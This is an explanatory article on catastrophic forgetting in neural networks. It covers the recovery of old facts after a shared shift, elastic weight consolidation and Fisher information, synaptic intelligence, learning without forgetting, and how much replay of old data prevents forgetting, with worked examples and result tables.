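Old answers sometimes return without further training on old data. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people. They split the possible answers to each question, such as birth cities, into two halves, and used one half for group A and the other for group B. They then trained the model on only 500 new people.

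When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from group B's half, recall of group B barely changed at first, but recall of group A collapsed to 12%. It then partly recovered while the model kept training on the same new facts, before a slower decline began, which Palit and colleagues call erosion.

At the lowest point, for 86% of group A's facts, the model still ranked the right answer above every other answer in that group's half. As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the model scores Paris at 5, Rome at 2, Tokyo at 1 and Lima at 0 for an old fact whose answer is Paris. If training adds 6 to the scores of Tokyo and Lima, the model answers "Tokyo", although Paris still leads Rome by 3. Removing the added 6 restores the right answer.

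### How a common shift hides old facts

Palit and colleagues reproduced the collapse, recovery and erosion in a much simpler memory. Each fact has a key that represents its subject:

key = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

Here μ is a direction shared by all the keys, e is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state. A normalization step then rescales the state to a fixed length, and a second layer turns it into a score for each possible answer.

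During training on n new facts, an old hidden state h moves at the rate

−(1/n) × Σ (new key · old key) × δ

where the sum runs over the new facts and δ is the gradient of each new fact's loss with respect to its own hidden state. This is the one-step formula from the two-weight example, with keys in place of inputs. In a space with many dimensions, the specific parts of different keys are almost at right angles, so the overlap between any two keys is close to α. All old states therefore move at roughly −α times the average δ.

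That average is large when all the new answers lie in one half, because every new fact pushes the scores towards that half. If the answers come from both halves, the pushes mostly cancel. The shared push also acts faster than the model learns individual facts, because it enters every state with weight α, whereas a fact's own correction enters its state with weight 1/n. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, as in the simulations, the shared weight is 64 times larger, which is why recall of group A collapses before the model has learned the new facts.

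Normalization later reverses the shift. If the shared part of a new fact's state has length s and the individual part has length σ, the individual part makes up a fraction σ/√(s² + σ²) of the state's length after normalization. When σ is 1, this fraction falls from 0.71 at s = 1 to 0.32 at s = 3, so a growing shared part weakens what is specific to each fact.

Early in training, this weakening helps, because the individual parts of the new states point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right answers, it does harm, and gradient descent shrinks the shared part again. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for this:

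ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_shared − sγ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions. γ_shared measures how far the shared direction favours the right answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_individual measures the same for the individual parts. The shared direction can move predictions into the correct half but can't separate the answers within it, so γ_shared soon falls close to zero. After that, s grows while γ_individual is negative and shrinks once it becomes positive. Old and new states share the shift, so the old facts become readable again as s shrinks.

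Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_shared. No term pulls the shift back, and in the simulations recall never recovered.

The timing of the recovery also fits the theory. Changing the Transformer's learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point of recall from step 34 to step 100, but in every case the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. This percentage changed with the number of new facts, as it did in the simple memory.

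### Why recovery is incomplete

Some of the shift can remain because the force that removes it fades as the model's errors on the new facts disappear. The output weights also stay partly biased towards the new answers. Freezing these weights in the simple memory raised recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

Each old state drifts in its own way because its key overlaps slightly more with some new keys than with others. Nothing in training reverses this drift. When the simple memory gave a wrong output for a group A fact, that output matched the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact.

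This slower loss resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe for new and familiar places. In their account, forgetting also decreases when there are more dimensions and when the old answer leads by a wider margin.

Preventing the collapse does not stop recall from eroding. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared component from every training step in the simple memory, recall of group A no longer collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% under ordinary training.

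### Removing the shift from trained models

Palit and colleagues tested whether the common shift causes the collapse in Transformers. For each attribute, they calculated the average change that training had made to the answer scores across all of group A's facts. When they subtracted this average from each fact's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They could not average in this way in a pretrained language model because the old facts come with many different prompts. Instead, they took the total change in each weight matrix since the start of training on the new facts and removed its main direction, the one that accounts for the most change. They used OLMo 2, a model with a billion weights, and 422 facts on which it initially scored 87%. Some runs taught it the randomly assigned employers, cities and languages of 250 invented people, while others taught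 it the manufacturers of real products.

The table shows recall of old facts at the lowest point of the collapse, or after 80 steps for OLMo 2.

| Model | As trained | Common shift removed | Main weight change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple memory | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, attention layers only | 12% | Nearly 100% | 57% |
| Transformer with feedforward layers | 53% | 99% | 100% |
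| OLMo 2, invented people | 28% | Not tested | 77% |
| OLMo 2, real products | 73% | Not tested | 88% |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on recall. In OLMo 2, the edit also reduced accuracy on the new facts, so it may simply have undone some of the training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models with equal accuracy on the new facts. At 34% accuracy on the product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

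Training by itself restored old facts only in the runs with invented people, where recall was 38% after 400 steps, well below the original 87%. With real products, recall kept falling, to 55% after 400 steps. Palit and colleagues propose that a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker, so the shared direction remains useful for the new facts and training never removes it. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of facts differ in other ways too, and the comparison covers only one pretrained model. Palit and colleagues also chose new answers that shared no first word piece with the old ones, which makes this kind of collapse more likely.

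### Which losses are reversible

Losses are reversible when the old distinctions survive but the rest of the network no longer uses them correctly. A new head can correct a mismatch with the features, and the old late layers can still work with early layers that have changed little. Removing a common shift can restore facts whose order within their own set of answers is intact. Continued training on new data alone can sometimes remove the shift, but the OLMo 2 results suggest that this is unreliable. The other repairs need old examples, a saved copy of some weights, or both.

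The evidence for permanent loss is strongest for knowledge specific to an old task or fact. Hess and colleagues' networks kept almost no measurable advantage from training on a particular set of classes. In Palit and colleagues' models, the separate drift of each old fact accumulated, and nothing reversed it. Later training can rebuild general features such as edge detectors because new images also contain edges, but it can't rebuild an invented person's birthday that the new data doesn't contain.

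How much of the old knowledge is erased, and how much is only out of reach, depends on the data and on how long training continues. Zheng and colleagues' model still held almost all of its old facts at the end of the new task. In Palit and colleagues' Transformer with feedforward layers, recall recovered from 53% to 93% but then fell to 75%. A sudden drop in performance soon after a change of task is therefore poor evidence that the network has lost the underlying knowledge, though the knowledge may still be lost after a partial recovery.

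## Can the weights that matter be protected?

Most ways of repairing a network after it has forgotten need old examples or a saved copy of its weights. Another approach limits forgetting in advance by adding a penalty on weight changes to the new task's loss. In the two-weight example, penalizing changes to the first weight but not the second would have prevented the forgetting, because changing the second weight alone is enough to fit both inputs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known method of this kind, uses the old data to estimate how strongly to penalize changes to each weight.

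### From a prior to a penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC from Bayes' rule. They treat the weights w as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. If the data of an old task A and a new task B are independent, then

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, so raising it is ordinary training. The second term describes which weights are plausible after task A and acts as a prior for task B. It contains everything the old data imply about the weights, so training on B with the exact prior would give the same result as joint training.

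No practical formula exists for this prior in a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the weights w_A that the network had after task A. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic, so the prior becomes a squared penalty. A full quadratic would need a number for every pair of weights, or a trillion numbers for a million weights, so EWC keeps only one number per weight:

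L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w_A,ᵢ)²

Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value. Fᵢ is the spring's stiffness, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The quadratic is accurate only near w_A, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected that to be enough because a network with many more weights than it needs probably has a good solution for task B close by.

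EWC can add a separate penalty for each task. A variant called online EWC keeps a single penalty centred on the latest weights, and sets its strength for each weight by a running sum over the tasks. Both versions resist changes to the weights more strongly over time. In a simplified model of a fixed-size network, *NORACL* (2026) derives a power-law decline in how much of each new task the network can store.

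### What Fisher information measures

The stiffness Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when that weight moves slightly. If a small change to the weight leaves every probability the same, its Fisher information is zero. The formula is

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²

where the average runs over old inputs x and over labels y drawn from the network's own probabilities. The value is never negative, so the penalty never rewards a change. Near a minimum it also matches the curvature of the old loss, although computing it takes only first derivatives.

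If a model of coin tosses has a single weight, the log-odds of heads, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of heads. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, because a small change in the log-odds barely affects a prediction that is already nearly certain.

### EWC with two weights

For a model that predicts numbers, the usual assumption is that each target equals the prediction plus Gaussian noise. If the noise has variance 1, the full Fisher matrix is the average of xxᵀ over the old inputs. The only old input in the two-weight example is a = (1, 0), so the matrix is diag(1, 0), which gives the first weight a stiffness of 1 and leaves the second free to move.

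| Penalty while training on b | Final weights | Prediction for a (target 1) | Prediction for b (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Plain squared penalty, strength 1 | (0.82, −0.24) | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| EWC, any positive λ | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

The weights (1, −0.75) fit b exactly and leave the first weight at its old value, so both terms of the EWC loss are zero there. With λ = 1 and small steps, the prediction for a dips to about 0.86 during training before the penalty brings it back to 1. The plain penalty resists changes to both weights equally. Changing its strength only moves the result along the line between (1, 0) and (0.64, −0.48), and no point on that line fits both inputs.

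EWC succeeds here partly because the old input lies along one of the axes. Suppose we rotate the whole example by 45 degrees, so that the old input is (0.71, 0.71) and the new one is (−0.14, 0.99). The rotation preserves all lengths and angles, and a perfect solution still exists. But every entry of the Fisher matrix is now 0.5, including the two on the diagonal, so EWC protects both weights equally and reduces to the plain penalty. With λ = 2, it again ends with predictions of 0.82 and 0.30.

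Including the off-diagonal entries would have prevented this, because they show that raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount leaves the old prediction unchanged. Training with a full-matrix penalty would reach the perfect solution, as would projecting each training step onto directions that don't affect old predictions.

The diagonal discards much more in real networks than in the rotated example. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) treats the full Fisher matrix and its diagonal as vectors and reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 between them. For the plain penalty, the similarity was 0.01. In the rotated example, both values are 0.71.

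### Importance gathered during training

EWC measures importance after the old task has ended, in a separate pass through its data. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, instead measure it while the network learns the task. At each step, the loss falls by approximately minus the sum, over all weights, of the weight's gradient times its change. Synaptic intelligence (SI) adds up each weight's share of this fall over the whole task to get a total ωᵢ, and then computes

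Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

Here Δᵢ is the distance between the weight's starting and final values, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. While the network learns the next task, SI adds the penalty c Σᵢ Ωᵢ (wᵢ − w_A,ᵢ)². Dividing by the squared distance makes the penalty approximate the old loss, so moving the weights back to where they started would add a penalty about equal to the amount by which the original training reduced that loss.

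In the two-weight example, learning *a* moves only the first weight, from 0 to 1, and the loss falls by 0.5. The importances are therefore 0.5 and 0, and SI's penalty with c = 1 equals EWC's with λ = 1. In the rotated version, both weights contribute equally, so SI also becomes a plain penalty. With real data, noise in small-batch gradients usually makes SI overestimate importance, and Zenke and colleagues compensate by setting c below 1.

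### Penalizing changed outputs

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem introduced in 2016, lets any weight change as long as the network's old answers stay the same. It has no old images to check those answers on, so it uses the new ones. A saved copy of the old network assigns each new image a probability for every old class, and the network in training learns to reproduce those probabilities along with the new labels. For example, a network that moves from zeros and ones to twos and threes also learns to match the saved copy's probabilities that each new digit is a zero or a one.

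Van de Ven and Tolias give the added loss for one image as

−T² Σ_c ỹ_c log p_c

where ỹ_c is the copy's probability for old class c and p_c is the current network's. Before computing both sets of probabilities, LwF divides the networks' scores by a "temperature" T, typically 2. This makes the probabilities less extreme, so that the unlikely classes also carry information. Running the old copy on every new image adds to the cost of training.

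This approach works only if holding the outputs steady on new inputs also holds them steady on old ones. In the two-weight example it doesn't. The old model predicts 0.6 for b, which conflicts with the new target of 0. If the two goals count equally, training stops at a prediction of 0.3 for b and at the weights (0.82, −0.24), where the plain penalty also stopped. A classifier with a separate head for each task avoids this conflict, because the old and new targets apply to different outputs.

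### The first evidence for EWC

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST, in which every task uses all ten digits but shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. Over three tasks, a network with naive training forgot the earlier shuffles. A plain squared penalty preserved the first task better but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones, and its error rose only modestly over a longer sequence.

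They also compared the Fisher information of pairs of tasks to see whether both tasks relied on the same weights. When the shuffle affected only a small central square of the image, the tasks shared weights throughout the network. When it affected nearly the whole image, the tasks used largely different weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, where both tasks had the same digit labels.

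A second experiment trained one network on ten Atari video games in turn, returning to each game several times. In each game, random play scored 0 and play at human level or better scored 1, the maximum. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, but it didn't match the combined score of ten separate networks. The system also had a module that identified which game it was playing, a few weights specific to each game, and separate stores of recent play, so EWC was not the only part of the system that helped it avoid confusing the games.

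To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of networks trained on a single game. Noise that mostly affected weights with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly over all the weights, so the Fisher values did indicate importance. But noise restricted to weights that were irrelevant according to their Fisher values did just as much harm as noise that mostly affected low-Fisher weights. It should have done none, so EWC was leaving some useful weights unprotected.

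Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Their results support the original ranking of the methods, but they could not match the original accuracy. Over ten permuted tasks, EWC clearly beat naive training only on the first task, because naive training forgot fairly little. EWC's benefit was larger when the tasks rotated the digits instead of shuffling their pixels.

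### Comparisons across the three settings

Van de Ven and Tolias compared the methods in all three incremental settings, using the same network for each method and searching for the best penalty strength. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks, in per cent. In the class-incremental version of permuted MNIST, the network must identify the shuffle as well as the digit.

| Method | Split MNIST: task / domain / class | Permuted MNIST: task / domain / class |
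|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 87.2 / 59.2 / 19.9 | 81.8 / 78.5 / 17.3 |
| EWC | 98.6 / 64.0 / 20.0 | 94.7 / 94.3 / 25.0 |
| SI | 99.1 / 65.4 / 20.0 | 94.8 / 95.3 / 29.3 |
| LwF | 99.6 / 71.5 / 23.9 | 69.8 / 72.6 / 22.6 |
| Joint training | 99.7 / 98.4 / 97.9 | 97.7 / 97.6 / 97.6 |

All three methods prevent nearly all forgetting on split MNIST when the network is told which pair a digit belongs to. EWC and SI also do well on permuted MNIST when they don't have to identify the shuffle. Permuted MNIST suits them because shuffled images from different tasks have little in common and can use different early weights. The same lack of resemblance hurts LwF, which does worse on permuted MNIST than naive training in the first two settings, evidently because keeping the old outputs steady on one shuffle does little for another.

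In the class-incremental setting, EWC and SI are no better than naive training on split MNIST. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports the same result, with accuracies of 19.8% for EWC and 19.7% for SI, about what a network would score if it classified only the last pair of digits correctly.

Hsu and colleagues also questioned how much EWC adds in the easier settings. On task-incremental split MNIST, naive training reached only 93.5% with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Switching to plain gradient descent raised this to 98.0%, slightly above EWC's 97.7%. A plain squared penalty reached 98.2%, and in the class-incremental setting it scored 22.5%, also above EWC. Weighting the penalty by importance therefore brought no measurable advantage on this benchmark, whereas it had made a large difference in Kirkpatrick and colleagues'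 test on permuted MNIST. The results of EWC and SI also varied widely with the strength of the penalty, which is difficult to tune if the old data are no longer available for testing.

### Why protected weights cannot separate old classes from new

The class-incremental failure would remain even if EWC measured importance perfectly. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two classes, class 0 at (−1, 1) and class 1 at (1, 1). A linear classifier can separate them with the weights (−1, 0) for class 0 and (1, 0) for class 1, ignoring the second coordinate, which is the same for both.

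Now suppose that a second task adds class 2 at (−1, −1) and class 3 at (1, −1), and that the classifier learns only to tell these two apart. The weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0) again do this perfectly. Even if the first task's weights never change, the input (−1, 1) now scores 1 for both class 0 and class 2. The second coordinate would separate the old classes from the new ones, but the network never learned to use it because no batch contained both an old and a new class. Its failure to tell class 0 from class 2 is therefore not a case of forgetting.

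Class-incremental training usually makes the scores of all classes compete, which further biases the network toward the new classes. Every image in the new task has a new label, so the network can reduce its loss by raising the new classes' scores for every input. It can do this by changing the weights of the new output units, which EWC leaves free because the old task never used them. The network then labels old digits as new ones even if all its old weights are intact, which is why the score is so close to 20%.

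### Does a better Fisher estimate help?

The original description of EWC didn't specify how to calculate the Fisher information, and researchers have since done it in several ways. Van de Ven (2025) compared five of them in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. The exact calculation requires a gradient for every possible label of every old example. Some programs save time by sampling one label per example from the network's probabilities. Others use the label observed in the data, which gives the "empirical Fisher". Two popular software libraries use a cruder version that sums the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel.

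Van de Ven tested these on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, in the task-incremental setting:

| Calculation | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all old examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled label per example | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Observed labels | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Observed labels, squared by batch | 83.4% | 667 s |
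| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

Using EWC raised accuracy by about 14 points or more, while the choice of calculation changed it by at most 1.6. That smaller difference is uncertain, since each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points. On split MNIST, the calculations reached practically the same best accuracy. However, the best penalty strength differed by orders of magnitude between calculations, so a strength copied from another paper can make EWC look much worse than it is. Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, using fewer examples if time is short.

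The empirical Fisher is too small on examples that the network has learned well. If a coin model gives heads a 99% chance and every observed toss was heads, its exact Fisher information is about 0.01 but the empirical value is 0.0001. In the two-weight example, the error on a is zero after training, so the empirical Fisher is also zero and EWC gives no protection. Increasing λ can offset values that are too small overall, and van de Ven and Tolias needed an unusually large λ on split MNIST. But λ multiplies every example's contribution equally, so it can't correct the balance between examples learned well and examples learned badly.

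Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, reverse the sign of the network's scores when calculating each weight's importance. With two classes, a correct prediction with 99% probability is then treated as if it had 1%, which raises the squared error term from 0.0001 to about 0.98. They report clear gains over EWC and SI, including in class-incremental tests without stored examples. They also argue that Memory Aware Synapses, a related method that measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's scores, can give high importance to weights behind large negative scores, which have almost no effect on the predicted probabilities.

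*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) proposes a repair that also works for problems other than classification. Wiest shows that EWC with the empirical Fisher penalizes the approximate change in each old example's loss. An example near its minimum loss therefore counts for little, even though later training could still ruin its prediction. Mislabelled examples, which have high losses, count for a lot. Wiest removes this imbalance by dividing each example's contribution by the squared length of its loss gradient at the network's output. If the error on a were small but not zero, this would restore the matrix diag(1, 0), but an example with exactly zero error still gets no protection. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, the change raised accuracy over EWC by 2.0 points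 (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Fisher with the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, obtaining this substitute took less than a second, compared with about 21 minutes for the Fisher. Task-incremental accuracy was 75.3% with the substitute, 76.0% with the Fisher and 61.8% without EWC. In the class-incremental setting, all three scored about 6%. The substitute needed rescaling, without which its task-incremental accuracy was only 61.5%.

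These changes all keep one number per weight, so they do nothing about the missing off-diagonal entries. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found a cheap way to include some of them. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and when there is a lot of noise, the gradients for different examples lie along nearly the same line. One direction μ, the average gradient, then describes most of the Fisher matrix, and the penalty becomes

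(λ/2) × c × (μ · (w − w_A))²

where c is a constant estimated from the gradients. This restricts movement along μ and leaves every other direction free, which is what the rotated two-weight example needed. In a small diffusion model, the diagonal approximation had a relative error of nearly 100% at every noise level. The new approximation was more accurate at medium and high noise.

Wang and colleagues measured forgetting by how far generated images of old classes moved away from real ones, so lower scores are better. They used five tasks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

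| Method | Forgetting on CIFAR-10 | Forgetting on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal EWC | 74.4 | 34.2 |
| One-direction EWC | 77.4 | 41.3 |
| Replay of generated images | 16.6 | 46.2 |
| Replay and diagonal EWC | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| Replay and one-direction EWC | 7.4 | 15.2 |

When used alone, the penalty with the more accurate Fisher estimate left the network forgetting at least as much as the diagonal one did. Wang and colleagues think the good solutions for different tasks were too far apart for any penalty centred on the old weights to lead to a network that suits both. The more accurate estimate reduced forgetting only when the network also trained on generated images of the old classes, which brought the solutions closer together.

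## Why does replaying old data work, and how much is needed?

EWC and similar penalties replace the old data with an estimate of which weights matter. Replay keeps some of the old data, or a substitute for it, and mixes it into later training. The network then minimizes

L(w) = L_new(w) + L_replay(w)

where L_replay is the loss on the replayed examples. If those examples represent the old data well, this is close to the loss that joint training minimizes. Any damage to the old predictions now raises the loss, so later steps work to undo it.

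### Replay with two weights

In the two-weight example, training on a and then b leaves the weights at (0.64, −0.48), with a prediction of 0.64 for a. Training on a again moves them to (1, −0.48). The weights' distance from the joint solution (1, −0.75) is 0.75 after the first round, 0.45 after the second and 0.27 after the third. Each further switch multiplies the distance by 0.6, so alternating between the examples eventually fits both.

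Training on a and b in the same batch leads to the same solution, because only (1, −0.75) gives zero loss on both. Unlike EWC, replay still finds the joint solution when we rotate the example by 45 degrees, because the old example's gradient supplies the direction to protect.

The share of old examples affects how far the prediction for an old example falls during training and how long it takes to recover. With equal shares and small steps, the prediction for a falls to 0.86 before it returns to 1. If only 1% of the examples are copies of a, it falls to 0.65 and takes about 30 times as long to recover. When no weights fit both examples, the share also determines the final compromise between them.

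In class-incremental learning, replay has another advantage over penalties because it puts old and new classes in the same batch, which lets the network learn to tell them apart.

### Choosing what to store

Experience replay, the simplest version, stores real examples in a buffer. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, repeat four operations:

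1. Take a batch of new examples.
2. Draw a batch of the same size at random from the buffer.
3. Take one gradient step on the two batches together.
4. Update the buffer with the new examples.

A replay buffer with limited space needs a rule for which examples to keep. Reservoir sampling stores every example until the buffer's M places are full. After that, it stores the n-th example with probability M/n, replacing a randomly chosen old one. An example already in the buffer stays there at this step with probability 1 − 1/n, and these probabilities multiply so that every example seen so far has the same chance, M/n, of being in the buffer. With 200 places and 10,000 examples seen, that chance is 2%. The rule doesn't require information about how long the stream is or where one task ends and the next begins.

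A uniform sample can miss whole classes when the buffer is tiny. If the buffer holds 85 examples drawn from 85 equally common classes, about 37% of the classes will have no stored example. Chaudhry and colleagues ran into this problem on a version of CIFAR-100, where reservoir sampling with an average of one place per class scored 3.5 points below a method that guaranteed each class a place. Three ways of choosing the examples within each class differed by less than half a point, so balance mattered more than the choice of image. Reservoir sampling did best once the buffer held at least three examples per class. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore suggest starting with reservoir sampling and switching to fixed places per class when some classes run low.

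### Overfitting to the buffer

Replaying from a small buffer repeats each stored example many times. If each step replays 10 of 200 stored examples, each one appears about 500 times in 10,000 steps. The network could memorize those 200 without retaining anything about other old examples.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, expected this to happen, so they used stored examples only to check each training step. Their method, GEM, computes the gradient g of the new loss and the gradient g_old of the loss on the stored examples. If g · g_old is negative, a small step on the new data would raise the old loss. GEM then replaces g with the nearest direction that would not:

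g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] × g_old

With several old tasks, GEM looks for the nearest direction that satisfies this condition for all of them at once.

In the two-weight example, the error on a starts at zero, so g_old is zero and GEM allows the first step on b. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step lowers the prediction for a to 0.964. From then on, GEM removes the part of each step that would lower it further, so only the second weight changes. Training ends at about (0.964, −0.72), which fits b exactly. GEM does not correct the error that the first step caused on a, so the prediction for a stays at 0.964.

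Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks, each with the MNIST digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 86% with GEM, 55% with EWC and 53% with naive training. Training on the same data in shuffled order gave 83%.

Overfitting to the stored examples did less harm than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had expected. Chaudhry and colleagues compared plain replay with a less compute-intensive version of GEM that uses one average gradient for all old tasks. On CIFAR-100, plain replay scored 1.7 points higher with one stored example per class and more than 5 points higher with 13. Across four benchmarks, storing one example per class raised accuracy by 7 to 17 points over methods with no buffer. Their explanation is that the new tasks' data act as a regularizer, which stops the network from fitting the stored examples too closely. They told the network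 which task each image came from, so these results do not cover the class-incremental setting, where small buffers preserve the features much better than the head.

### Stored outputs and generated examples

A buffer can also hold the network's old outputs for each example. Dark experience replay stores the raw scores for all classes and trains the network to reproduce them. These scores contain more information than a label, such as how much a handwritten 7 looked like a 1. Because the scores are for old inputs, they also avoid the conflict with new labels that can interfere with Learning without Forgetting.

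Generative replay trains a second model to produce data like the old data, then replays that model's samples instead of stored examples. For a classifier, a saved copy of the old network can label the samples. The generator limits the quality of the samples, and it must also keep learning new tasks without forgetting the old ones.

A language model can generate its own replay data because it produces text like its training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a model with 2 million weights to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate problems and answers from the earlier tasks. Training on these samples preserved accuracy on the earlier tasks, which otherwise collapsed.

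Marek and colleagues also compared two losses for replayed text. The usual one trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The other penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. If p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models assign to a text, the penalty is

average of [log p_old(text) − log p_new(text)]

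over texts that the old model generates. Training cannot change the first term, and the second is the ordinary next-token loss, so on self-generated text the two losses push the weights in the same direction on average. The penalty gives less noisy gradients because it compares the models' probabilities for every possible next token, whereas the ordinary loss uses only the one sampled.

### How much is enough?

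Accuracy usually rises with the size of the buffer, but with diminishing returns. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, GEM's average accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored images to 63.3% with 2,560, but doubling the buffer from there added only 2.1 points. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) found that an agent trained on 900 million frames from a sequence of tasks did nearly as well with a buffer of 50 million frames as with one of 450 million, and forgot slightly more with 5 million. In the lecture *Forgetting in Brains and Machines* (2026), van de Ven explains that a few samples can be enough because keeping knowledge is easier than learning it from the start.

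Large pretrained models can need surprisingly little. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text. When pretraining text made up 1% of the fine-tuning mixture, it prevented most of the forgetting and barely affected performance on the new text. They fitted the rise in loss on the pretraining data with the formula

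A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights and p is the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. More new data increases forgetting, while a larger model or more replay reduces it. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 6.4 times larger. It cuts the first term by about 75%. With the constants for mathematics problems, which differ greatly from the pretraining text, the cut is about 96%. For Wikipedia it is only about half, but there was less forgetting to prevent.

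Most people who fine-tune a published model don't have its pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) therefore tested approximate replay, which uses similar data from another source. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and replayed text from an open web collection. Each model learned one of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text, from 1,000 examples. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In some runs, they also penalized changes to the model's output probabilities on the new examples.

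The table shows the average loss on six tests of general ability, in points.

| Web texts per new example | No penalty | Weak penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Replaying three web texts per new example, combined with the weak penalty, reduced forgetting from 15.4 points to 2.0. The models improved on the new tasks by 2.7 points, compared with 2.5 under ordinary fine-tuning. The stronger penalty removed nearly all the forgetting even without replay, but it reduced the improvement on the new tasks to between 1.5 and 1.8 points. Replay was therefore most useful when the penalty was weak enough to leave the new learning intact. Most of its benefit came from the first web text per example.

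Replaying substitute data can also make forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues taught a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and replayed pretraining text from a different model family. The model forgot more than it did without replay when they used the ordinary next-token loss on this text, but almost nothing when they used the KL penalty instead. They suggest that the next-token loss taught the model another new distribution, while the penalty only kept its predictions steady. Riemer and colleagues used the next-token loss on substitute text and still cut forgetting by about two-thirds. They trained on 1,000 examples per task, compared with about 200,000 in the Verilog experiment, and used different models and replay text, so it is unclear why the results differ.

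The two studies also got different results with self-generated data. Marek and colleagues prompted the Llama model with only the start-of-text marker, and it produced varied samples that resembled its pretraining data. Replaying these with the KL penalty worked as well as replaying substitute text. Riemer and colleagues could not get samples diverse enough to make a meaningful difference.

No amount of replay helps if the model lacks the capacity for both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English and some Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight was close to its capacity, and a stronger penalty on forgetting made it learn less Spanish.

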